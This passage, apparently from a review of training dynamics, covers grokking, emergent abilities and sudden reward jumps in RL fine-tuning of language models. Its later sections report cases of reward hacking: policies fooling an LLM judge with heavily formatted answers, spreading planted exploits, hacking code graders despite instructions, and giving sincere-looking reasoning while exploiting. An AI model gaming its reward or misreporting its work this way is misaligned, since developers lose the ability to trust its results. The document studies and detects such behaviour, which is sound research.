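In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to complete tables of results for operations such as division modulo 97, which is division in a number system that wraps around after 96. They trained the network on half of the table, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all the training examples right. Its accuracy on the other half stayed barely above chance until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000.

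The late rise looks sudden in the published chart because the time axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, the wait would fill the first tenth of the run and the full rise most of the rest. People were surprised by how late the network generalised. The delay was longer with less data. When training covered 25–30% of the entries in a table of permutations, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together.

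Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the possible pairs. It placed each number on a circle, added two numbers $a$ and $b$ by rotating, and gave each possible answer $c$ a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

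where $k$ runs over five frequencies and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each. All five cosines equal 1 when $c$ is the right answer, and for other values of $c$ they partly cancel. Removing these frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. One measure, the restricted loss, is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Another, the excluded loss, is its error on the training examples when those frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. Training went through three phases:

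1. Up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised the training examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circular algorithm gradually took over. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary test loss stayed flat.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, cleared away the remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly fell.

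This network did reorganise itself, but it built most of the new algorithm before the jump. A spike at the jump would have coincided with the clearing-up. The two measures also require knowing the finished algorithm, so nobody can compute them during a run whose outcome is unknown. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

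### Weight size, rank and gradient norm during grokking

That network's weights shrank smoothly while the algorithm formed and sharply during the final phase, which made weight size a plausible cause of the delay in generalizing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to a mismatch between the weight sizes that suit the training data and those that suit new data. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

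Later work separated the effect of weight size from that of step size. With Adam, the effective learning rate is roughly $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, the ordinary learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights make each step relatively larger. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) periodically rescaled the weights to keep their length roughly constant. The network still generalised quickly and reliably when the learning rate was high enough. In a version with extra normalisation layers, it did so only after they applied weight decay to those layers' scale parameters.

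Lyle and colleagues could also choose when grokking happened by raising the learning rate. After several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for generalisation, raising it to 0.01 triggered grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not. It is therefore worth checking whether the learning rate changed shortly before a jump. They also tried raising the rate repeatedly on agents that play Atari games. The results varied from game to game, and high rates sometimes made training unstable.

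Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested another possible cause of grokking, the fall in effective rank that often accompanies it. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. All 29 transformers that generalised had memorised their training data by step 250, but their test accuracy reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after a model reached 95%, whether it did so early or late. Limiting the rank from the start did not speed up generalisation and often prevented it, so the fall in rank was a symptom of grokking and not its cause.

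The same study includes a parallel to the claim about spikes, from supervised training. In a simpler network without attention, the gradient norm peaked just after test accuracy reached 95%. Each gradient used the whole training set, so an unusual batch can't explain the peak. But the peak came at the end of the rise in accuracy, when the network had already learned to generalise, and the effective rank had hardly changed.

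Mehendale and Chopra also measured how closely a network's hidden units follow regular waves, as they come to do when the network groks. This measure rose before test accuracy did, but it also rose in every network that memorised its data and never generalised. Without those failed runs for comparison, it would have looked like a good early warning.

### Why a reward plateau is different

Sun and colleagues borrowed the word grokking for their reward jump, but the plateaus before the jumps differ. During a grokking plateau, the network has memorised the training examples and fails only on new ones, whereas a policy on a reward plateau usually fails on its training problems as well and has memorised nothing.

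A supervised network is given the right answer to every training example at every step. After it has fitted them, the small remaining error and weight decay can keep moving it towards a solution that also works on other examples. A policy has no right answer to learn from until it samples one. Until then, weight decay still acts, but a pass/fail reward gives no information about which solutions would work. A policy can still make gradual, hidden progress during a reward plateau, but that progress has to come from rare successes, partial credit or easier prompts.

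There can be exceptions. A policy that trains repeatedly on a small set of prompts could memorise their answers first and learn a general method later. Its training reward would then be high while its score on new prompts stayed flat, as in the original experiments.

### Sudden changes in language-model pretraining

Internal structure can also form abruptly in larger networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. For example, after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, such a head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr".

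In models with more than one layer, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the benefit of a longer context, measured as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The training loss also showed a small bump, which did not coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay.

Changing the architecture so that induction heads form more easily made the gain occur earlier and allowed even one-layer models to improve. Small models benefited much less from context when their induction heads were removed. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and is based on about 15 checkpoints per run.

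Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, went further by intervening in the training of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. BERT's loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Some attention heads began to link grammatically related words at the start of this drop, and scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards. When the researchers penalised such links throughout training, the grammatical ability did not emerge. An equivalent test for a reward jump would suppress a suspected new structure during the plateau and check whether the jump still occurred.

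A sudden change of this kind may involve very little of the network. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer's weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time before the induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length.

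*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses KL divergence, alongside word length and vocabulary, as a sign of sudden change. Because these measures changed abruptly at the same time, the paper concludes that the model really reorganised. However, word length and vocabulary describe the text a model produces, and a change in that text would tend to move all these measures together. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that its internal computation did.

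Two studies from 2026 look for delays like those of grokking in pretraining, where a model sees most text only once and there is no natural test set. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, divided grammar questions by whether their key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of question, models with 35 to 130 million parameters generally reached 80% accuracy first on the questions with familiar phrases. Random divisions of the same size rarely produced such long delays. The researchers kept only the kinds of question that showed a significant delay, so the result shows that such delays exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

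*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li et al., 2026) reports that different groups of training data enter a grokking stage at different times in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The routes tokens take become more similar across examples even after the training loss levels off. Muckatira and colleagues object that the study measured the model's abilities after further fine-tuning, so pretraining alone may not explain the delays.

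### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The dispute over emergent abilities concerns charts where each point is a separate trained model and the horizontal axis is model size or training compute, rather than progress through a single training run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion.

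Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. They assume that the chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with model size. Many tests, however, give credit only if every token is right. If an answer has $L$ tokens, each independently right with probability $q$, the chance of full credit is about $q^L$, as in Huang and colleagues' chains of operations.

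Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.97 | 19.4 | 54% |

The model's accuracy on each step of an answer can improve steadily while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. If accuracy per step rose in a straight line from 0.50 to 1.00 over 500 updates, the share of fully correct answers would take 391 updates to reach 10% and only another 104 to reach 90%.

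Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden gains became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, so some of the earlier zeros had come from using too few questions to detect rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice.

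Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual progress. They found that the probability of the right answer was improving even in small models whose accuracy was near chance. But they also found jumps on some classification tasks, which don't require a long chain of correct steps. Another weakness is that the formula assumes each step succeeds or fails independently. If a model gets either every step right or every step wrong, a per-step accuracy of 0.70 means full success 70% of the time.

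Later evidence supports both sides. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that tasks with a sudden gain between finished models improved smoothly during training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on two broad knowledge tests began to rise sharply only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This threshold remained when the score was the probability of the right choice, which is continuous. The drops that Chen and colleagues saw in BERT also persisted with continuous scores.

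Some thresholds follow from a network's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing the score wouldn't let a transformer with fewer layers solve it. This shows that real thresholds exist, but a particular published jump may still have come from the scoring.

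### What changes between random seeds

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give another reason why smooth and sudden curves can both be accurate. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models differed in size and in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump from failure to success.

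The split between success and failure remained when a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer, replaced exact matching. It also appeared when a half-billion-parameter Qwen model was partly reset 80 times and trained further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run was in the higher range. This jump was real but modest, because most of the difference was whether the model had learned to answer in the required format.

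Reinforcement learning can divide runs in the same way. In the text-game experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, for example, most runs learned to switch tools either for every rule or for none. A jump in one run's reward curve therefore does not show that another seed would produce one, and averaging over several seeds can make abrupt gains look gradual.

The dispute has narrowed as a result. Both sides accept that an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden, and there are now good examples of jumps that still appear under a different score. To tell whether a particular jump is real, researchers have to check it individually, with a continuous score and several random seeds.

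### When the score is also the training signal

Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore a finished model without changing it. In RLVR, the all-or-nothing score is usually also the reward, so it affects how the policy learns as well as how the chart looks.

The 20-step task shows how large this effect can be. Let one weight $\theta$ set the accuracy per step, $q=\sigma(\theta)$, as in the one-number policy. Under the plain policy gradient, the average push on $\theta$ is

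$$\begin{aligned}\text{reward only if all 20 steps are right:}\quad & 20\,q^{20}(1-q)\\ \text{reward for the share of steps right:}\quad & q(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

At an accuracy of 0.70, the all-or-nothing reward pushes about 44 times more weakly than the partial one. At 0.97 it pushes about 11 times harder. Integrating these gives the time each stretch takes, in the units of the earlier growth equations:

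| Reward | From 0.70 to 0.90 per step | From 0.90 to 0.97 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Only if all 20 steps are right | 48 | 4 |
| Share of steps right | 10 | 26 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, accuracy per step improves about four times as fast in the later stretch as in the earlier one, so plotting the share of correct steps would soften the jump but not remove it. The argument that a jump is only an effect of scoring is therefore weaker for a training reward than for a test of finished models.

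It can still help to record the share of correct steps without rewarding it. If that share climbs while full success stays near zero, the policy is improving during the plateau in a way the full-success score doesn't measure. If both stay flat, the policy is either not improving or improving in ways that neither score measures. Rewarding the share has its own risks, since partial credit alone did not lead to a jump on the HAS puzzles.

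### How smooth averages can contain sudden gains

All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look abrupt, while averaging over tasks can smooth out abrupt gains. Suppose a policy masters 100 tasks one after another at even intervals over 1,000 updates, each in a jump lasting 20 updates. Only about two tasks are jumping at any moment, so the average rises in almost a straight line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found this pattern in supervised training. Their method splits each change in the loss into contributions from different directions in weight space, then groups the examples whose losses change together. In both arithmetic and English text, it revealed sudden improvements on particular groups that the smooth overall loss had hidden. An average can also hide declines. When the models in Olsson and colleagues' study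 formed induction heads, they became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

The same reasoning applies to the smooth curves in studies of how reinforcement learning improves with computing power. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the average success rate on 1,000 held-out prompts with

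$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ the starting success rate, $A$ the eventual ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the amount of computation at which half the gain is reached, and $B$ the steepness. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, so they can't rule out a plateau at the start.

The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of computation, but it need not have a plateau on a linear axis. With $B=1$, for example, the gain is proportional to $C/(C+C_{\mathrm{mid}})$, which rises fastest at the beginning. If every update uses the same amount of computation, $B$ would have to be about 42 for the average to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain between updates 450 and 500.

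Abrupt learning on every prompt could also produce a smooth average of this form. Suppose the policy goes from always failing a prompt to always solving it in a single update, and this happens at a different time for each prompt. The average is then the share of prompts the policy has learned to solve. If the jump times follow a log-logistic distribution, with a few early, most in the middle and a long tail of late ones, the average follows the formula exactly, with $R_0=0$ and $A=1$. One prompt's jump would raise an average over 1,000 prompts by only 0.1 percentage points. But gradual progress on every prompt could produce the same average, so the good fit does not favour either explanation.

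*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both this formula and a simpler one, in which reward rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each explains over 99% of the variation on average. Forecasts up to twice the compute used for the fit were reliable for mathematics and for average scores. They were less reliable for coding and planning, which the paper attributes to noisy training. Recording the success rate on each prompt at frequent intervals would show whether some of that noise consists of separate jumps.

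## How to tell a real gain from a faulty reward or a chance spike

Rescoring a jump and repeating it with other random seeds can show that the policy does earn its reward more often, but so does a policy that exploits a flaw in its grader, perhaps on every seed. Gradient norm and per-update KL respond to how fast the success rate rises, whatever the grader counts as success, so they can spike in the same way for a spreading exploit as for a real gain.

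### The run that jumped from 5% to 95%

The clearest example comes from Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played*. For a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions, Su used GRPO to train four models on four reward mixtures each. Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. The other trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o set the reward by comparing each answer with the reference answer. It also scored the policy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions the policy never trained on.

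Judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 updates, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. The curves looked just like those of a policy that had found a solution, with a long plateau, a steep rise and success on new questions. Su became suspicious because the gain was so large and sudden, and no other run had shown a similar one.

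Su then searched 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training for the reference answer or its main words. The judge had accepted 31.3% of the responses, up from 5.3% before training, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, down from 8.0%. About 40 of the 47 accepted responses therefore lacked the reference answer, and the policy was no more accurate than at the start. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of responses, and 16.0% contained the reference answer.

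Searching for words can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. But for the three other models in Su's SimpleQA comparison, the search found at least as many matches as the judge had accepted, so such misses are unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

The judge's grades were also consistent. When it graded the same responses five times, it accepted between 32% and 34% each time, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade in all five rounds. Repeated grading reveals random errors, but it can't reveal a bias that affects every round in the same way.

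The bias seemed to favor longer, heavily formatted responses, since the responses had become much longer, with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". To test whether this style mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat several models' answers without changing their content, then judged them again. The starting model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and two of the normal policies gained about as much. Su does not report checking the rewritten answers against the reference, so some of the gain could come from GPT-4o correcting errors.

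Su also writes that reformatting barely changed the suspect policy's scores because the policy had already exploited the judge's preferences. The figures only partly support this. When GPT-4o reformatted the answers, the policy lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA but gained 10.0 on SimpleQA, nearly as much as the others. When a newer OpenAI model reformatted them, the policy lost 1.3 points on SimpleQA and 5.3 on HotpotQA, while the two comparison models gained 12 to 17 points.

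Su does not explain why the curve reached about 95% when the judge accepted only 31.3% of the final sample. The evidence of a faulty reward does not depend on the 95% figure, but nobody checked the answers at the curve's peak against the reference. The case shows that reward can jump without the model solving the intended task, but Su does not report gradient norm or KL divergence, so we can't tell whether either spiked at the same time.

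Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with five lines asking only whether the two answers meant the same thing. Su reports no hacking in "many more" runs since then, but does not say how many. If the usual rate was one run in 16, it would take 47 runs to bring the chance of seeing no hacking below 5%.

### Exploits that spread quickly, slowly or not at all

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes exploits that the AI company planted on purpose. It trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts under rules such as using no commas. Part of the reward was for following the rules, and part was for including a word that the prompt never mentioned, such as "silver":

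$$R=(1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}}+w\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the hidden reward. The researchers could count exactly how many responses used the exploit, because a response either contains the word or does not.

The share of responses containing "silver" rose from almost none to about half over roughly 20 updates. The spread of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two updates of that point, then fell to nearly zero. The one-number policy predicts this peak at a success rate of 50%. A meaningless word thus produced the same peak in the training signal as a correct solution would have.

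Words that were rarer at the start took longer to spread. In stories about an ancient forest, "forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of responses before training and reached half of them after 11 updates. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 updates. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at update 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to spread, but the lowest rate it tested was 0.16%, which is what one appearance in 640 responses would give. The experiment is weak evidence about exploits that start at one in a million.

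The intended task also affected how quickly the exploit spread. With "silver" as the hidden word, the exploit reached half of the responses after 38 updates when the visible reward required passing every rule at once, which the policy almost never did. It took 77 updates when the policy could earn partial credit on seven rules and kept improving. A long plateau on the intended task may therefore favour an exploit, because the policy gets little reward signal for anything else.

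*SimHack* (2026) finds that the timing of the jump depends on the rest of the training recipe as well as the initial rate of hacking. A policy that rarely hacks at first can still amplify an exploit quickly. But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit the reward when training began from their released versions.

Learning an exploit can also make a model worse at the real task. In the programming experiment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of programs that passed the training grader rose to 86%, while the share that passed an independent grader peaked at 49% near update 100 and then fell to 12%. Rewarding format alone can do similar damage. In a single run, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model earned reward only for putting its answers in the required tags. Its score rose from 44% to 100%, while its accuracy on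 school mathematics fell from 23% to 2.5%.

Reward hacking can develop gradually, so a smooth reward curve doesn't rule it out. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with deliberately flawed graders and a secure grader for comparison. In the reinforcement-learning run shown in its *Investigating reward hacking*, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed tests missed, so a gap between two graders doesn't always prove hacking.

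KL can rise without any gain. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write 20-character summaries, using a reward that fell as the length moved away from 20. Very early in training, the policy began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers, and KL to the reference was high. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, so the reward gradient vanished. The KL penalty still supplied a gradient, which brought KL back down to about 0.05. Despite the title, this looks more like collapse than reward hacking, because long responses earn a poor reward.

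Penalising KL does not reliably prevent hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on programming tasks with three known exploits. The prompts described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. They tested three KL penalty strengths, including zero, and all four models learned to hack under most of them. In one run, the model learned to hack and then stopped, so the first appearance of an exploit does not show that it will last.

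### Six tests for a jump

The order below puts doubts about the reward first, because the later tests matter much less if the policy has only fooled its grader.

| Test | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Grade the same rollouts with an independent grader | A flaw in the training grader explains the gain |
| 2. Try new tasks, with the independent grader | The policy memorised answers or learned a trick specific to its training prompts |
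| 3. Read samples from before and after the jump | The gain is only a change of format, or an exploit that both graders miss |
| 4. Compare trainer and sampler probabilities | Numerical mismatch caused the spike |
| 5. Repeat the run from a checkpoint before the jump | One lucky batch caused the jump |
| 6. Score later successes under earlier checkpoints | The solution first became possible at the jump |

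An independent grader needs to have different weaknesses from the one used in training. Su's SimpleQA test used new questions but the same judge as in training, so it had the same bias. *Countdown-Code* uses the true reward only to detect hacking, not in training, so the policy cannot optimise against it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two judges, one biased and one unbiased, to date the start of hacking. At each update, it averages the biased judge's score minus the unbiased judge's score over all sampled responses. It also measures how many of the high-scoring responses use a known shortcut. It dates the start of hacking to the first update where both smoothed measures pass their thresholds. A gap that opens at the jump is much more worrying than a constant gap, which may only mean that one judge is more lenient.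 It is especially worrying if a new habit spreads among the best-scoring responses at the same time.

New tasks should differ from the training tasks in more than their details. DELTA, for example, also tested the policy on harder bouncing-ball problems and new combinations of features. Success on such tasks is hard to explain by memorisation, provided the grader checks the actual result. A trick that exploits the grader will often work on new tasks too, so this test comes after the change of grader.

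It helps to read samples from before and after the jump in shuffled order, without knowing which are which. The reader should check the answer, code or actions themselves rather than rely on the policy's account of them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tracked a policy's reasoning about a fixed set of exploits. At update 40, the reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions. By update 200, it treated only 14% as correct and described 74% as wrong. A new exploit may therefore come with an explanation that looks sincere. Golechha and colleagues found that a strong KL penalty made one model more likely to hack while writing as though it were solving the problem.

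Samples can also show how much of a real gain comes from better formatting. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on school mathematics rose from zero to 8.9% in 80 updates. The share of responses that put the answer in the required box rose from 23% to 69%. The paper attributes the accuracy gain first to this change in formatting and then to some improvement in arithmetic.

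If the gain holds up, engineers can then check whether the spike that came with it had a numerical cause. They can save the batch, recompute its probabilities in both the sampler and the trainer with the same weights, and see whether the spike remains when the two agree. Checking the average gap is not enough, because it can hide a large gap on a single token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a mixture-of-experts model in which the sampler and the trainer send a token through different parts of the network. The sampler may give the token a probability of 0.9 and the trainer 0.001, which is enough to produce a huge false gradient. In a batch of 768,000 tokens, that one token changes the average log-probability gap by less than 0.00001.

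### Repeating the run from before the jump

Repeating a run from a checkpoint before the jump requires restoring the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, since all of these affect what happens next. It is best to replay the run once with nothing changed, to confirm that the jump returns, and then several times with only the random draws for later rollouts changed. If the jump depended on one lucky batch, most of these changed runs should lack it or reach it much later.

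In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran repeats of this kind on arithmetic puzzles. They based the reward on solving the puzzle and also tracked how often the policy admitted that an attempt had failed. With the same settings and hardware, all five replays were bit-for-bit identical. They then restored a run at update 150 and continued it ten times with different rollouts. By update 300, the share of failures the policy admitted ranged from 11% to 88% across the continuations, while the share of puzzles solved varied much less.

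That was the widest range in eight such tests, and the standard deviation in a typical test was about 10 percentage points. Even so, two continuations can reach similar reward while behaving very differently in ways the reward doesn't constrain. A jump that recurs in every repeat is good evidence that the gain was no accident, but the policies may not have reorganised in the same way.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) applies the method to individual problems. It continued training five times from one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checkpoint and followed 696 prompts that counted as unsolved at that checkpoint. On average, 14.9% of them became solved, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points across the continuations. The rate was thus very repeatable, but the average does not show whether the same prompts were solved each time.

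Restarting training from the beginning gives a less controlled comparison. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the run that reached 8.9% was repeated with the same recipe and a different seed, and the second run was still at 1.3% when training ended. Two runs aren't enough to tell whether the slower one would have jumped later. A few more runs would still leave much uncertainty. Even if five out of five continuations jump, the true chance of a jump could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level.

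Another continuation can use random rewards, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses to test what a model can already do. If the jump recurs under random rewards, the policy did not need the grader's feedback to find the solution.

### Was the solution becoming likelier before the jump?

The sixth test takes successful rollouts from after the jump and calculates their probability under earlier checkpoints. A steady rise in that probability through the plateau would suggest amplification rather than late discovery, as would a steady rise in the success rate on a logarithmic plot.

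*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) scores fixed text in this way, using 232 correct solutions that a solver program constructed for arithmetic puzzles. Between updates 25 and 450, these solutions became less probable, especially in their opening steps, even though the policy's single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 43%. The policy had concentrated on fewer kinds of solution. The test therefore has to use solutions that the later policy writes, since training may have made other correct solutions less probable.

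Even then, the probability of a particular text is not the probability of success, because many texts can express the same method and training also changes wording. If changes in style alone lower a 1,000-token rollout's log-probability by 0.01 per token under the earlier checkpoint, the whole text is about 22,000 times less likely under that checkpoint, though the method may have been just as common. Scoring failed rollouts from the same late checkpoint is useful for comparison, since they share much of the style.

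Sampling the earlier checkpoint directly avoids this problem when successes are not too rare. If 10,000 attempts contain no successes, the success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.03%. Those attempts would take about as much sampling as 13 updates in Sun and colleagues' run, which is little compared with a 450-update plateau.

For rarer behaviour, EleutherAI tried a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers supplied the first few words of a model's reasoning, chosen to make an exploit likelier, and let the model continue. They then corrected for having supplied them:

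$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model would have begun with the words $y_i$, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source of the openings would produce them. If one attempt in ten ends in an exploit, and each opening is a thousand times less likely to come from the model than from the source, the estimated exploit rate is one in 10,000.

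The openings came from a copy of the model, GPT-OSS-20b, that EleutherAI had fine-tuned on exploits. At the first checkpoint, about 3 attempts in 10,000 ended in an exploit, but the estimate was 3 in a billion. Early estimates were generally two to five orders of magnitude too low, and some later ones exceeded 100%. The early estimates were too low because the supplied openings were mostly about exploiting the grader, whereas early exploits tended to arise by accident. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 observed exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning.

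The trend was more useful than the level. After the first few checkpoints, it ranked all six cases in which an exploit later became common above all ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. Also, the main model learned from examples of exploits rather than by reinforcement learning. EleutherAI has not yet shown that the trend can predict which exploit or solution will become common in a single RL run.

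### Capping the updates where the spike occurs

None of the six tests shows that a spike contributed to the jump. One can test this directly by restarting training from a checkpoint shortly before the spike, limiting how far each update can move the policy, and checking whether the jump still occurs. The comparison would be an unrestricted run from the same checkpoint with the same prompts.

The cap should limit the change in the policy. A threshold on the gradient norm limits that change only indirectly, because Adam rescales the gradient afterwards. Ratio clipping is also inadequate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that it places no hard bound on an update and has no effect while the old and new probabilities are identical, as they are in the first step on a batch. *LoGRA* (2026) instead gives each update a KL budget, which falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats over 300 updates.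 It subtracts an estimate of trainer-sampler mismatch, up to half the budget. A similar budget, set to the typical per-update KL on the plateau, would remove the spike while letting training continue.

A capped run will probably be slower whatever the spike means. For the one-number policy under GRPO with large groups, if the push is capped at 0.10, its value at a success rate of 1%, the climb from 10% to 90% still happens but takes 44 units of time instead of 11. The capped run therefore needs several times as many updates, and it should be judged by whether the jump happens, not when.

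If the jump still happens, but more gradually, the spike was a by-product of a fast climb. If it doesn't happen even with ample time, large updates probably helped cause it, perhaps by carrying the policy past a point where small steps get stuck. That would make reorganisation more plausible, but establishing it would require internal measurements.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) shows how to add a further control. Its experiment branched supervised training runs from one state saved before they generalised, then held the length of the weight vector fixed, at its existing value in one branch and 15% higher in another. Both branches applied the same operation at every step, but the second took more than three times as long to generalise. The equivalent here would be a branch with the cap set too high to take effect, or one with the same restriction applied at random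 updates away from the spike.

No published experiment appears to have limited the size of updates during a reward jump in a language model. The closest work in reinforcement learning is about performance collapse. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) compared PPO with and without gradient clipping. Clipping delayed the drop in performance after its peak but did not prevent it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a model trained without ratio clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on mathematics within 100 updates. Its gradients exploded only around update 150, and performance then fell sharply, so the explosion came too late to explain the gain.

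Supervised grokking is a closer parallel. After a network has memorised its training data, its loss sometimes stays near zero for long stretches between sudden spikes, and test accuracy can jump at the same time as a spike. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) found that raising epsilon, a small constant in Adam's formula, removed both the spikes and the grokking. Raising epsilon also changes the size of ordinary steps, so the experiment does not show whether the network needed the spikes to grok.

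*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces these spikes to low numerical precision. Once the network is very confident, ordinary software rounds the gradient for the right answer to zero. When the network later becomes less certain about a few examples, their gradients return and Adam takes a very large step, as it can after any period of very small gradients. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) removed this rounding error in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*.

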